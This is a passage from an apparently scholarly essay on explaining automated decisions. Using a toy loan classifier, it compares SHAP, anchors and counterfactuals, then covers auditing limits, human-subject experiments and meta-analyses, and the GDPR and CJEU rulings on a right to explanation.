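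SHAP is harder to fool, because it averages over much of the input space. But its values at x depend only on the classifier's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x. If the bank records income and age precisely enough, a random sample contains no such inputs. A deep tree can then give every sampled input a tiny leaf with any label, and label the rest of the space so that the SHAP values come out right. Günther and colleagues prove the same for classifiers that add up one curve per feature, if each curve can be a tree of any depth. SHAP recovers the curves of such a classifier exactly, but the applicant sees only one point on each curve.

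If an anchor has a precision of 95%, the tree's exceptions can lie wherever the sample falls. A perfect anchor, with a precision of 100%, fixes the decision throughout a region, so it is informative for any tree, as long as some applicants fall in the region.

Counterfactuals can also be weak or strong. A weak counterfactual is any altered case that gets the opposite decision. Knowing that the bank grants loans at an income of £45,000 does not alone rule out a refusal at £46,000. A strong counterfactual is the closest such case, so it also guarantees that every closer case gets the original decision. It is informative even for very large sets of classifiers. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search by rules of thumb and return weak counterfactuals.

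The positive results rely on the classifier being restricted. For example, a tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves. If the recipient learns about one altered case, the tree needs a leaf for it, so one fewer is available for fitting random labels. Limiting how fast a differentiable function's output can change has a similar effect. A recipient who knows the altered case's score as well as its label can infer that every case close enough to it must get the same decision.

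### How far the theorems reach

Günther and colleagues conclude that when the classifier is a complex black box, these explanations "do not provide any tangible information whatsoever" about it. This seems too strong for anchors. Suppose an anchor covers 10% of applicants with a precision of 95%. Anyone who predicts the same decision for a randomly chosen applicant in that group will be right 95% of the time, whatever the classifier looks like. The complexity doesn't fall because, in the third step of the calculation, the classifier is chosen after the sample is drawn, so its exceptions can be the people in the sample, whereas a real bank has already chosen its classifier. Their conclusion is closer to the truth for someone who wants to reapply, because a planned application is not a random draw and might be one of the exceptions.

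The theorems show that an applicant who relies on a counterfactual is making an assumption about the bank's model that the explanation doesn't support. They don't show that a particular counterfactual will fail, because they cover every possible classifier, and most banks don't use one that refuses people at £46,000 after accepting them at £45,000.

The argument against SHAP also depends on the features being continuous. It fails on the loan form because 14 of the other 15 inputs share at least one answer with the applicant's, and the SHAP values there are informative. Günther and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid.

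Because the test for informativeness has only two outcomes, an explanation can also pass it while revealing very little. With 30 yes/no features, a weak counterfactual reveals the classifier's output for only one of more than a billion inputs. This reduces the complexity, so the counterfactual passes, but the applicant learns almost nothing. Gradients have the same problem. Let β be a limit on how fast the slopes can change. If β is zero, the function is linear, and its output and gradient at x determine it completely. For any finite β, the gradient still counts as informative, even if β is so large that the gradient provides no useful information about the next applicant. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much an explanation reveals to future work.

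One objection is that a local explanation should give the rationale for one decision and need not cover others. One reply is that every practical method examines the classifier's behaviour on other inputs, so the explanation necessarily restricts what that behaviour can be. This reply is convincing for an applicant who asks what to change, because that question is about another input. It matters less for someone who only wants to know whether the bank had the right income on file.

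*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024), whose theorem came up earlier, takes a different approach. As Günther and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that feature attributions often fail to test properties of the classifier in general settings. Testing a particular property is a stricter requirement than reducing complexity. In the loan case, the four SHAP values reduce 32,768 classifiers to seven, but they don't show whether being over 25 and asking for a small amount is enough to get the loan. The impossibility result about one question therefore supports the one about information in general, and vice versa, but they are not the same result. A recipient with a specific question should check whether the explanation answers it, even if the explanation is informative.

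### Stating where an explanation holds

A recipient who can't assume the classifier is simple needs more from the explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius around x and a limit on how much the gradient changes within that radius, provided the recipient also knows the slopes are bounded.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, by largely the same group, develops this remedy. In one example, a 32-year-old applicant has an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year, so she will have the money at 34. By then her age and income will also have changed, and the bank's advice doesn't guarantee that a $14,000 balance will still get her the loan. She also assumes that a higher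 balance would be at least as good as $14,000.

An explanation card states which of these assumptions hold. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It adds that:

- the advice stays valid with any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account
- housing and other credits make no difference
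- a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision
- applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

The warning about the checking account is valuable because opening one seems harmless and an ordinary counterfactual would not mention it. The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if it remains valid throughout a box around the altered case, or if the same change works for everyone in a box around the original case. It is not enough to know that more savings would also be fine, because that covers only a single line through the input space. The theorem sets no minimum size for the box, so the card has to state the box's size.

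The second example is a SHAP explanation for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a plot of many patients' SHAP values for age rises with age. The predicted risk can still fall with age, as it does in one of the paper's cases, because the SHAP values of the other features can change with age too. The doctor therefore can't conclude from the plot that the software would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. To detect this problem, the card's program takes the region around the patient that contains the 50 most similar patients, changes the age of each case there while keeping everything else fixed, and plots the largest and smallest change in the prediction. If the two curves are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to judge how age affects the prediction.

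The paper also gives a bound for SHAP. If, within a region, each feature leaves a variance of at most ε unexplained in its own SHAP value, then a sum of one curve per feature reproduces the classifier there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. The bound can be loose. With ten features and ε = 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring the error directly, as the paper also suggests, is more useful.

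All this is easiest for whoever holds the model. The bank can read the box for a counterfactual off its decision tree, but an outsider can't. So the cards make the provider responsible for stating an explanation's limits, and the recipient must trust the provider.

### Checking explanations against a file of decisions

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could do without that trust. They imagine a company that screens job applicants with software and wants its explanations to make it look fair. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, has n randomly drawn cases with the decision and explanation for each, but can't submit new cases.

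For this purpose, a local explanation of x is a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region of inputs containing x and g_x is a simple classifier meant to imitate the black box b within that region. An anchor fits this definition exactly, with a box as the region and a classifier that always returns the same decision. Gradient explanations implicitly use a small ball and a linear classifier, and LIME does something similar. SHAP doesn't fit, because its values come with neither a region nor a classifier.

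Two quantities describe each explanation:

- The local loss is the share of the region on which the simple classifier is wrong: P[ g_x(x′) ≠ b(x′), given that x′ is in R_x ].
- The local mass is the probability that a randomly drawn case falls in the region: P[ x′ is in R_x ].

For an anchor, the local loss is one minus the precision, and the local mass is the coverage. A provider could get a local loss of zero by choosing a region that contains only x, but that explanation would just repeat the decision.

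The auditor chooses γ, the highest acceptable local loss, and tries to estimate the share of people whose explanations exceed it. To test one person's explanation, the auditor needs records of other people in the same region. Suppose one person in a million falls in that region and the auditor has 10,000 records. The expected number of other people in the region is 0.01, so there is about a 99% chance that the file contains nobody who can be used to test the explanation. The auditor would need a million records to find one such person on average, and 100 million to find a hundred.

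If all 10,000 explanations have regions this small, the file still contains about 100 tests, because there are nearly 100 million ways to pair an explanation with another person's record. But these tests are spread over many explanations, usually one for each. If 10% of the tests fail, one explanation in ten may be completely wrong, or every explanation may be wrong on 10% of its region. With γ = 0.2, the share of unacceptable explanations is 10% in the first case and zero in the second, and one test per explanation can't distinguish the two.

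Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turn this into a lower bound. The locality λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation, and ε is the larger of the two tolerances that the auditor allows in the estimate. For any auditor and nearly any distribution of cases, there are a classifier and a set of anchor-like explanations for which the estimate has at least a one in three chance of being wrong if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

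where c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the number of cases required is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ. Their upper bound grows in proportion to 1/λ too, so auditing is feasible if the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the file in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other.

An auditor who wanted only the average local loss would need far less data, since even 100 scattered tests give a rough estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg avoid the average because it can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. That makes sense for protecting individuals, but a regulator looking for a first sign of trouble might find the average sufficient.

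The smaller the regions are, the worse the problem is in practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the classifier gives the middle one a different label from the other two. Any explanation of a case on the outer sphere that uses a ball and a linear classifier is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or has a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With only 14 features, this bound is less than one in 1.5 million. They believe that explanations of images are similarly local, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph provides very little information about any other photograph.

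Explanations can be much easier to check when the input is a form with a few dozen questions. The lowest average coverage for Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors on tabular data was 1.1%. A rule with that coverage would apply to about 110 of 10,000 records, which is enough to show if the rule is badly wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be auditable on this kind of data.

Their bound also depends on the smallest region, which may belong to very few people. Bressan and colleagues prove a lemma that limits how many people can have such small regions. Let α be the size of the largest collection of cases in which no case lies in another's region. The share of people whose regions have a probability of λ or less is then at most 2λα. If α is 1,000, at most 0.2% of people can have regions with a probability of one in a million or less. An auditor could then check most explanations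 and miss only those of unusual applicants, who may need the check most.

The larger the region a provider gives, the more it reveals about its classifier and the easier its claim is to test. A provider can avoid this scrutiny by giving a tiny region or none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also warn that an explanation can have a low local loss, and so pass an audit, but still mislead people in other ways.

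### What more access would change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see an independent auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward. They leave open what kind of access would be enough. The table shows what each kind of access would add in the loan case.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| one letter of refusal | whether the rule fits the applicant | everything about other inputs |
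| a file of decisions and explanations | rules that cover many people in the file | rules that cover few people |
| free queries | any counterfactual, and a random sample from any region | that the bank uses the same system for real applicants |
| the model itself | for a decision tree, every input in a region | that the bank uses this model, and how common each kind of applicant is |

Being able to query the classifier freely removes the main obstacle, because the auditor no longer has to wait for people who happen to fall in a region. Even if a region has a probability of one in a million, the auditor can invent 1,000 applications inside it and submit them. But the result describes invented applicants, and the auditor needs outside data to know which of them resemble real ones.

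*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much explanations help an auditor who can choose the queries. The auditor wants to know whether a feature, such as a postcode that might stand in for race, ever affects the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 1% of such pairs would get different decisions, 300 pairs have about a 95% chance of including one.

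With a linear classifier and an exact counterfactual, one query is enough to check whether the classifier uses a feature such as the postcode. The closest input with the opposite decision always lies in the direction of the classifier's weights, so if the counterfactual leaves the postcode unchanged, the postcode has a weight of zero and never affects a decision. Anchors are less dependable. In the worst case, a truthful anchor gives no information beyond the decision itself, because its region extends away from the boundary. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, however, typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries needed.

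The paper also describes a general strategy for a finite set of possible classifiers. The auditor keeps track of the classifiers that fit the answers so far and picks the query whose least helpful answer would rule out the most of them. The audit ends when all the remaining classifiers agree on whether the feature matters enough to report. In the loan case, the auditor would start with 65,536 classifiers.

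The single-query result depends on knowing that the classifier is linear. The bank's classifier in the loan example is not linear, and its closest counterfactual might change only the age and the amount. An auditor who assumed linearity would then wrongly conclude that having a job never matters. Yadav and colleagues also assume in this analysis that the provider answers truthfully. With one more query, the auditor can confirm that an altered case gets the opposite decision, but not that it is the closest such case.

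Banks and other providers also have a reason to resist giving such informative explanations. An exact counterfactual for a linear classifier reveals the relative size of all its weights, which the owner may regard as a trade secret. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect providers to strongly resist full disclosure for the same reason. If the provider may withhold the model, it can at best offer the applicant a region large enough for someone else to test.

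## What people can do with an explanation

People must understand an explanation to test it or act on it. The 2018 definitions require a human-interpretable domain E but don't require any test on people. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied what people want from an explanation, and more recent experiments have measured what people can do with one.

### What people expect

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thinks most AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what laypeople can use. His main findings all affect the choice of E.

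Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls this alternative the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a contrastive question is often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ, not every cause. When a classifier has two labels, the obvious foil is the other label, which is a good reason to put counterfactuals in E.

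The young applicant may have a different foil in mind. Suppose a friend, a clerk over 25 without a car, asked for a small loan and got it. Their forms differ in age, job and amount. The answer to "why her and not me?" is the age and the amount, because changing those two would have been enough to get the loan. The job makes no difference without a car. A program could find this answer by looking for reversals among these three differences only. But it would need the friend's form as an extra input, and the 2018 definitions include only the classifier and the instance.

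People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and their selection can depend on how abnormal a cause is or whether someone could have controlled it. SHAP does not select features, and LIME may not select the ones a person would mention. If nearly all applicants are over 25, a bank employee would probably mention the young applicant's age first. An adviser would start with the job and the car, because the applicant can change those. Miller describes this selection as biased. It also lets a dishonest explainer leave things out, as the bank did when it cited a woman's lack of a job but not her sex.

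Miller's third finding is that probabilities persuade people less than causes do. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless they are also told what causes it. "We refuse 95% of applicants like you" is an accurate way to report an anchor, but the applicant will want to know why, and what was different about the other 5%. A sufficient reason doesn't raise the second question, because it has no exceptions.

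Explanation is also social, because in a conversation the explainer adapts the answer to what they think the other person believes. An applicant who already knows that the bank prefers older borrowers needs to hear about the amount. Another who suspects that the bank refused them because of their postcode needs to hear that the classifier doesn't use it. This fits Günther and colleagues' finding that the information in an explanation depends on what the recipient already knew. The clinical software in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* allows some of this adaptation by letting doctors ask follow-up questions. The answer is then a series of elements of E that the recipient helps to choose.

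Most of this research concerns how people explain everyday events and each other's behavior. Miller cites an argument that people will expect the same kinds of explanation from artificial agents because they attribute human-like traits to them. Even if so, the research mainly describes which explanations people give and accept, and people can accept an explanation that doesn't help them make a better decision.

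### Idealisation or rationalisation

An explanation short enough to follow usually leaves something out. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand a black box through a surrogate that simplifies it.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that an explanation produced after the fact by a second algorithm need not give the reason for the black box's prediction. Rudin's objection that a surrogate can make the same predictions from different features supports this claim. Babic and colleagues also warn that doctors who read such an explanation may wrongly believe they understand the black box better.

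Will Fleisher (2022) answers the charge in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He points out that scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, yet scientists learn from them. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the law still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Fleisher argues we should think of surrogates as idealised models of this kind.

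The critics' best reply is that physicists know what the ideal gas law leaves out and roughly when it stops working, while an applicant who receives a list of weights knows neither. A defender of Fleisher's view could respond that this is a reason to state the surrogate's limits, not to give up on surrogates.

Whether a simplification is harmless depends partly on the question being asked. The linear surrogate for the loan classifier correctly shows that a "yes" never counts against anyone, which is enough for an applicant who worries that owning a car might hurt their chances. It is less suitable for an applicant who is planning what to change, because it leaves out the pairs of answers that matter in combination. Telling this applicant that the surrogate is wrong about two of the 16 inputs would not help much without identifying those inputs.

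Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) write in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. If so, measuring faithfulness can't show whether an explanation helps people understand, and researchers have to test it with people.

### Predicting the classifier and catching its errors

Experimenters use several tasks, which test different abilities.

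| Task | What participants do | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | predict the classifier's output from an input and its explanation | would the bank grant this application? |
| Counterfactual simulation | see an input, its output and the explanation, then predict the output for an altered input | what if the applicant bought a car? |
| Error detection | judge whether the classifier is wrong | would this person have repaid after all? |
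| Joint decision | decide for themselves with the classifier's help | should the bank grant the loan? |

The first two tasks measure simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's outputs given its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) credits the distinction between the two tasks to Hase and Bansal. Counterfactual simulation is usually the harder of the two, because an explanation such as "not over 25, not a clerk → deny" already contains the output for the original case.

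In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with people, on text and tables. They compared LIME, Anchors, a method that shows how an input must change to cross the decision boundary, a method based on typical examples, and a combination of all four. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a classifier's output on tables, and the typical examples helped them predict its output on altered inputs.

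Such studies are hard to scale, so some researchers replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its title that these models can answer without using the explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* avoids this problem by using a fixed calculation, but acknowledges that this measures what a formula can extract from an explanation rather than what a person can understand.

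An early test of error detection used the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students said they trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The result is encouraging for developers, but the fault was unusually easy to see, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

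Later results vary. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) cites a study whose title contradicts its own, *Feature-based explanations don't help people detect misclassifications of online toxicity*. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), people predicted incomes. Showing them similar examples improved their accuracy compared with no AI help, but only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, feature-based explanations tended to make people rely on it more, whereas someone whose job is to catch errors needs an explanation that makes them rely on it less.

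### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most experiments measure joint decisions, and two meta-analyses from 2026 combine their results. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks and measured the share of decisions that participants got right. The effects are standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals.

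People who received an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who decided without help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This gain would lift an average participant to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group, but the predictions alone could account for it. People who received both predictions and explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16) better than people who received just the predictions, enough to lift an average participant to about the 54th percentile of the predictions-only group.

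Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from a poor description of how participants were assigned to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, and the 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, close to Haag's figure. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35, than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. People presumably overrode the AI when it was right, followed it when it was wrong, or both.

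The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002), although Guo and colleagues cite it as showing no significant improvement from explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that their result is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. It also excluded simple classifiers, so the finding may not apply to software like the bank's.

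*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviews experiments with saliency maps. It concludes that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while factors related to the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

Experiments may also underestimate what people could do with practice. A participant who never finds out which decisions were right can't learn when to follow an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave feedback on performance during the main task, some with explanations and some without. A loan officer who uses the same software for years and sees who repays might do better than someone who tries it for 20 minutes.

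### Weights, rules and counterfactuals compared

Haag also compared explanation types and found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. This result can't show whether rules work better than counterfactuals, because Haag put anchors, which are a kind of rule, in the same category as counterfactuals. Haag interprets the results using cognitive fit theory, the theory that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. If that is right, each form could help in some tasks and not in others, and an average across tasks would not show this.

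Cau and Spano (2025) ran the experiment closest to the loan case in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. They asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan requests. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's prediction, and the others saw the prediction with similar examples, feature weights, a rule or a counterfactual.

In Cau and Spano's study, feature weights did not improve people's accuracy more than the other kinds of AI help did. Counterfactuals raised accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people follow it more often and reduced their mental effort. Cau and Spano write more cautiously elsewhere in the paper that counterfactuals potentially improve overall accuracy.

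The choice of cases makes these results hard to apply to a real bank. The model was 83% accurate in testing, but half of the predictions that participants saw were wrong, so that there were enough mistakes to study how people respond to them. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 50% in the experiment but 83% on ordinary cases, so the same increase in reliance could be much more useful outside the laboratory.

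A second paper, Cau and Spano (2025), *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combines data from this experiment with data from one on hiring, 242 people in total. In the loan task, it compares SHAP feature weights with Anchors rules. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct human decision were 1.46 times as high with feature weights as with rules or general summaries of the model. That would raise an accuracy of 50% to 59%. The AI's stated confidence had a larger effect, with high confidence multiplying the odds by 2.83. Because the analysis leaves out people who saw no explanation, it can't show whether the weights improved decisions or the rules and summaries made them worse.

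When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, feature weights made people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking less likely to copy the mistake, and people who do enjoy it more likely to. This is the reverse of what one might expect, and it comes from only 133 decisions and just reaches significance (p = 0.041), so the result needs to be repeated before anyone designs software around it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier text experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The table shows how much each explanation changed the share of correct answers.

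| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| words highlighted by LIME | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| two similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| words highlighted at random | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random highlights contained no information about the classifier, but they produced a gain about two thirds as large as LIME's. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or trust the software more. Without this control group, LIME's whole gain would have looked like evidence for its explanations.

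In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation, including one that experts wrote, changed their accuracy by more than 0.02. People can already tell whether a review is positive, so an explanation could not help much.

### Liking an explanation

Questionnaires are easier to run than these experiments, but people often rate explanations more favorably than their performance justifies. A pilot study cited in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that users preferred prose explanations to SHAP plots. This can help in choosing how to present an explanation, but it doesn't show that the prose helped readers do anything better. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, the form of explanation that people found harder to understand was the one that improved their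 accuracy. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

Part of the confusion comes from designers' goals. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found several projects that explicitly set out to build trust. More trust is an improvement only if the software deserves it. In the wolf and husky experiment, the explanations worked because they lowered trust. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) collects hypotheses from psychology, including that explanations help people predict what will happen and that they reinforce what people already believe. An explanation that only reinforced existing beliefs could get excellent ratings from a loan officer without correcting any mistakes.

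In the two experiments of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Experts who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result delegated more often and more effectively. It remains open whether an explanation of a single decision would have the same effect.

### Judging an explanation by its use

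The experiments seem to conflict partly because "does it help?" has no answer until someone says what the explanation is for. Guo and colleagues make this precise with decision theory. They describe a use by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world s, how likely each state is, and a utility u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. The value of a piece of information V is how much it improves the best available choice:

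value of V = E[ max over a of E(u(a, s) | V) ] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

The first term is the average result for an ideal decision-maker who sees V, and the second is the result for one who doesn't.

For example, suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 if the biopsy finds a disease, 0 if the biopsied patient is healthy, and 0.5 if the doctor doesn't order one. Using hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimate that all the information about a patient adds about 0.12 to the utility, roughly a quarter of what the doctor could achieve without looking at the patient. No explanation can add more than that for a doctor who already makes the best uninformed choice. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating this limit first, then measuring how well people decide without explanations, and only then testing the explanation. This would have predicted the null result for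 the book and beer reviews.

They also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction. The program computed the explanation from these, so the explanation contains no further information about the patient. It helps real doctors only because they don't extract all the information in the features on their own.

The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related. A refused applicant doesn't know how the bank's classifier works and wants to find out, so an explanation can give them new information even if they reason perfectly.

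The loan case shows how much this depends on the use. Suppose the applicant wants to get a loan on the next application, changes take no money or effort, and all 32,768 classifiers that fit the refusal are equally likely. The table shows the best chance of success after each explanation.

| What the applicant learns | Best chance if they can change anything | Best chance if their age stays the same |
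|---|---|---|
| only the decision | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| not over 25, not a clerk → deny | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| over 25 and at most 5k → grant | 1 | 1/2 |
| clerk and owns a car → grant | 1 | 1 |
| the four exact SHAP values | 1 | 3/7 |

The rule is informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, but it doesn't improve the applicant's chances. The counterfactual about age and amount is useless to someone who can't wait until they are over 25. From the SHAP values, an ideal reasoner could work out that changing all four answers is certain to succeed, since all seven classifiers that remain possible would grant the changed application. This wouldn't help applicants who can't change their age.

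Guo and colleagues judge explanations by their use, but they can include people who want to understand a decision without acting on it by treating the person's belief as the action and scoring it for accuracy. Someone still has to specify which belief, because an applicant who wants to know whether the bank had the right income on file needs a different explanation from one who wants to know whether the bank treats young people fairly. The framework also leaves out any value in simply receiving an answer, which may matter a great deal to a person the bank has refused.

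A developer of the loan classifier has to decide whether to change it. The counterfactual about the job and the car helps by showing that a clerk with a car can borrow more than 5k at any age, which may be a mistake. To find out, the developer needs two numbers that wouldn't help the applicant: how many past borrowers the rule covers and how often they failed to repay.

An auditor deciding whether to investigate the bank for age discrimination needs to know whether age alone ever changes a decision, for any applicant. The best evidence is a pair of applications for a small loan from people with neither a clerk's job nor a car. The bank grants the loan to the applicant over 25 and denies it to the younger one. Age alone changes the decision in three of the eight possible pairs, but the young applicant's own form is not in any of them. An auditor who changed only the age on that form would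 see "deny" both times and might close the case.

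## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The law requires the bank to answer some of a refused applicant's questions. European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and American credit law each set some requirements for the content of the answer. None of them prescribes a form such as weights or rules, so someone has to work out which forms meet the requirements.

### The right of access in the GDPR

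Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company may still automate the decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

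Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo et al., 2025) attributes the dispute to the regulation mentioning an explanation only in its recitals, not in its articles. Meanwhile, France and Hungary wrote the right into their national laws.

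A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

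In CK's case, one company calculated the score and another refused the contract. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court had already ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A credit agency can therefore owe someone an explanation even if it didn't refuse the contract itself.

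### Why neither a formula nor "equal weighting" is enough

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The information also showed her to have very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with what had happened.

CK then tried to have the 2019 ruling enforced, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list had four items:

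- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The CJEU requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the software used. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the company can't avoid giving one because its system is complex.

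Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets these requirements, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The problem is how hard they are to follow, not how much they reveal. The loan classifier's complete logic fits into one sentence: the bank lends to people over 25 who want at most 5k, and to clerks who own a car. The bank would probably comply by sending the applicant this sentence, but not by sending the weights of a neural network.

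The words "actually applied" add a condition missing from the 2018 definitions, which allow an explanation that is true only of the surrogate. A bank that sent the applicant such an explanation would be describing a procedure it doesn't use, even if the rules were easy to read.

It is less clear how literally to take the word "procedure", which matters because queries alone can't reveal the mechanism behind a decision. The Court doesn't want every step described, so an accurate account of how the result depends on the data may well be enough, but the Court does not say so in the judgment.

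### Showing how different data would have changed the result

The judgment comes closest to naming a method when it discusses profiling like CK's, where it describes something very like a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU writes that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

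The Court describes one form of explanation that a national court could accept, and leaves room for others. It doesn't say how many variations the company must describe, or whether they must be changes the person can make, though the phrase "the extent to which" suggests more than one variation. The fact that no single change would have reversed the young applicant's refusal is also information of this kind, and a letter giving only the nearest counterfactual might not convey it.

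A counterfactual also has to be true of the company's own classifier. Counterfactuals taken from a surrogate often aren't, as the LORE experiments showed. A company would have little excuse for sending one out untested, because it can run the altered case through its classifier before writing the letter.

The guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, which the Court cites, go further in one respect. According to State and colleagues, they recommend as good practice that companies explain why they consider each category of data relevant. No method in the earlier sections can provide that reason. For example, a counterfactual can show that being over 25 would have helped, but not why the bank thinks age matters.

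### Trade secrets and who does the checking

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this position, because it generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion of this kind. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the information but, according to the GDPR's recitals, should not be refused all of it.

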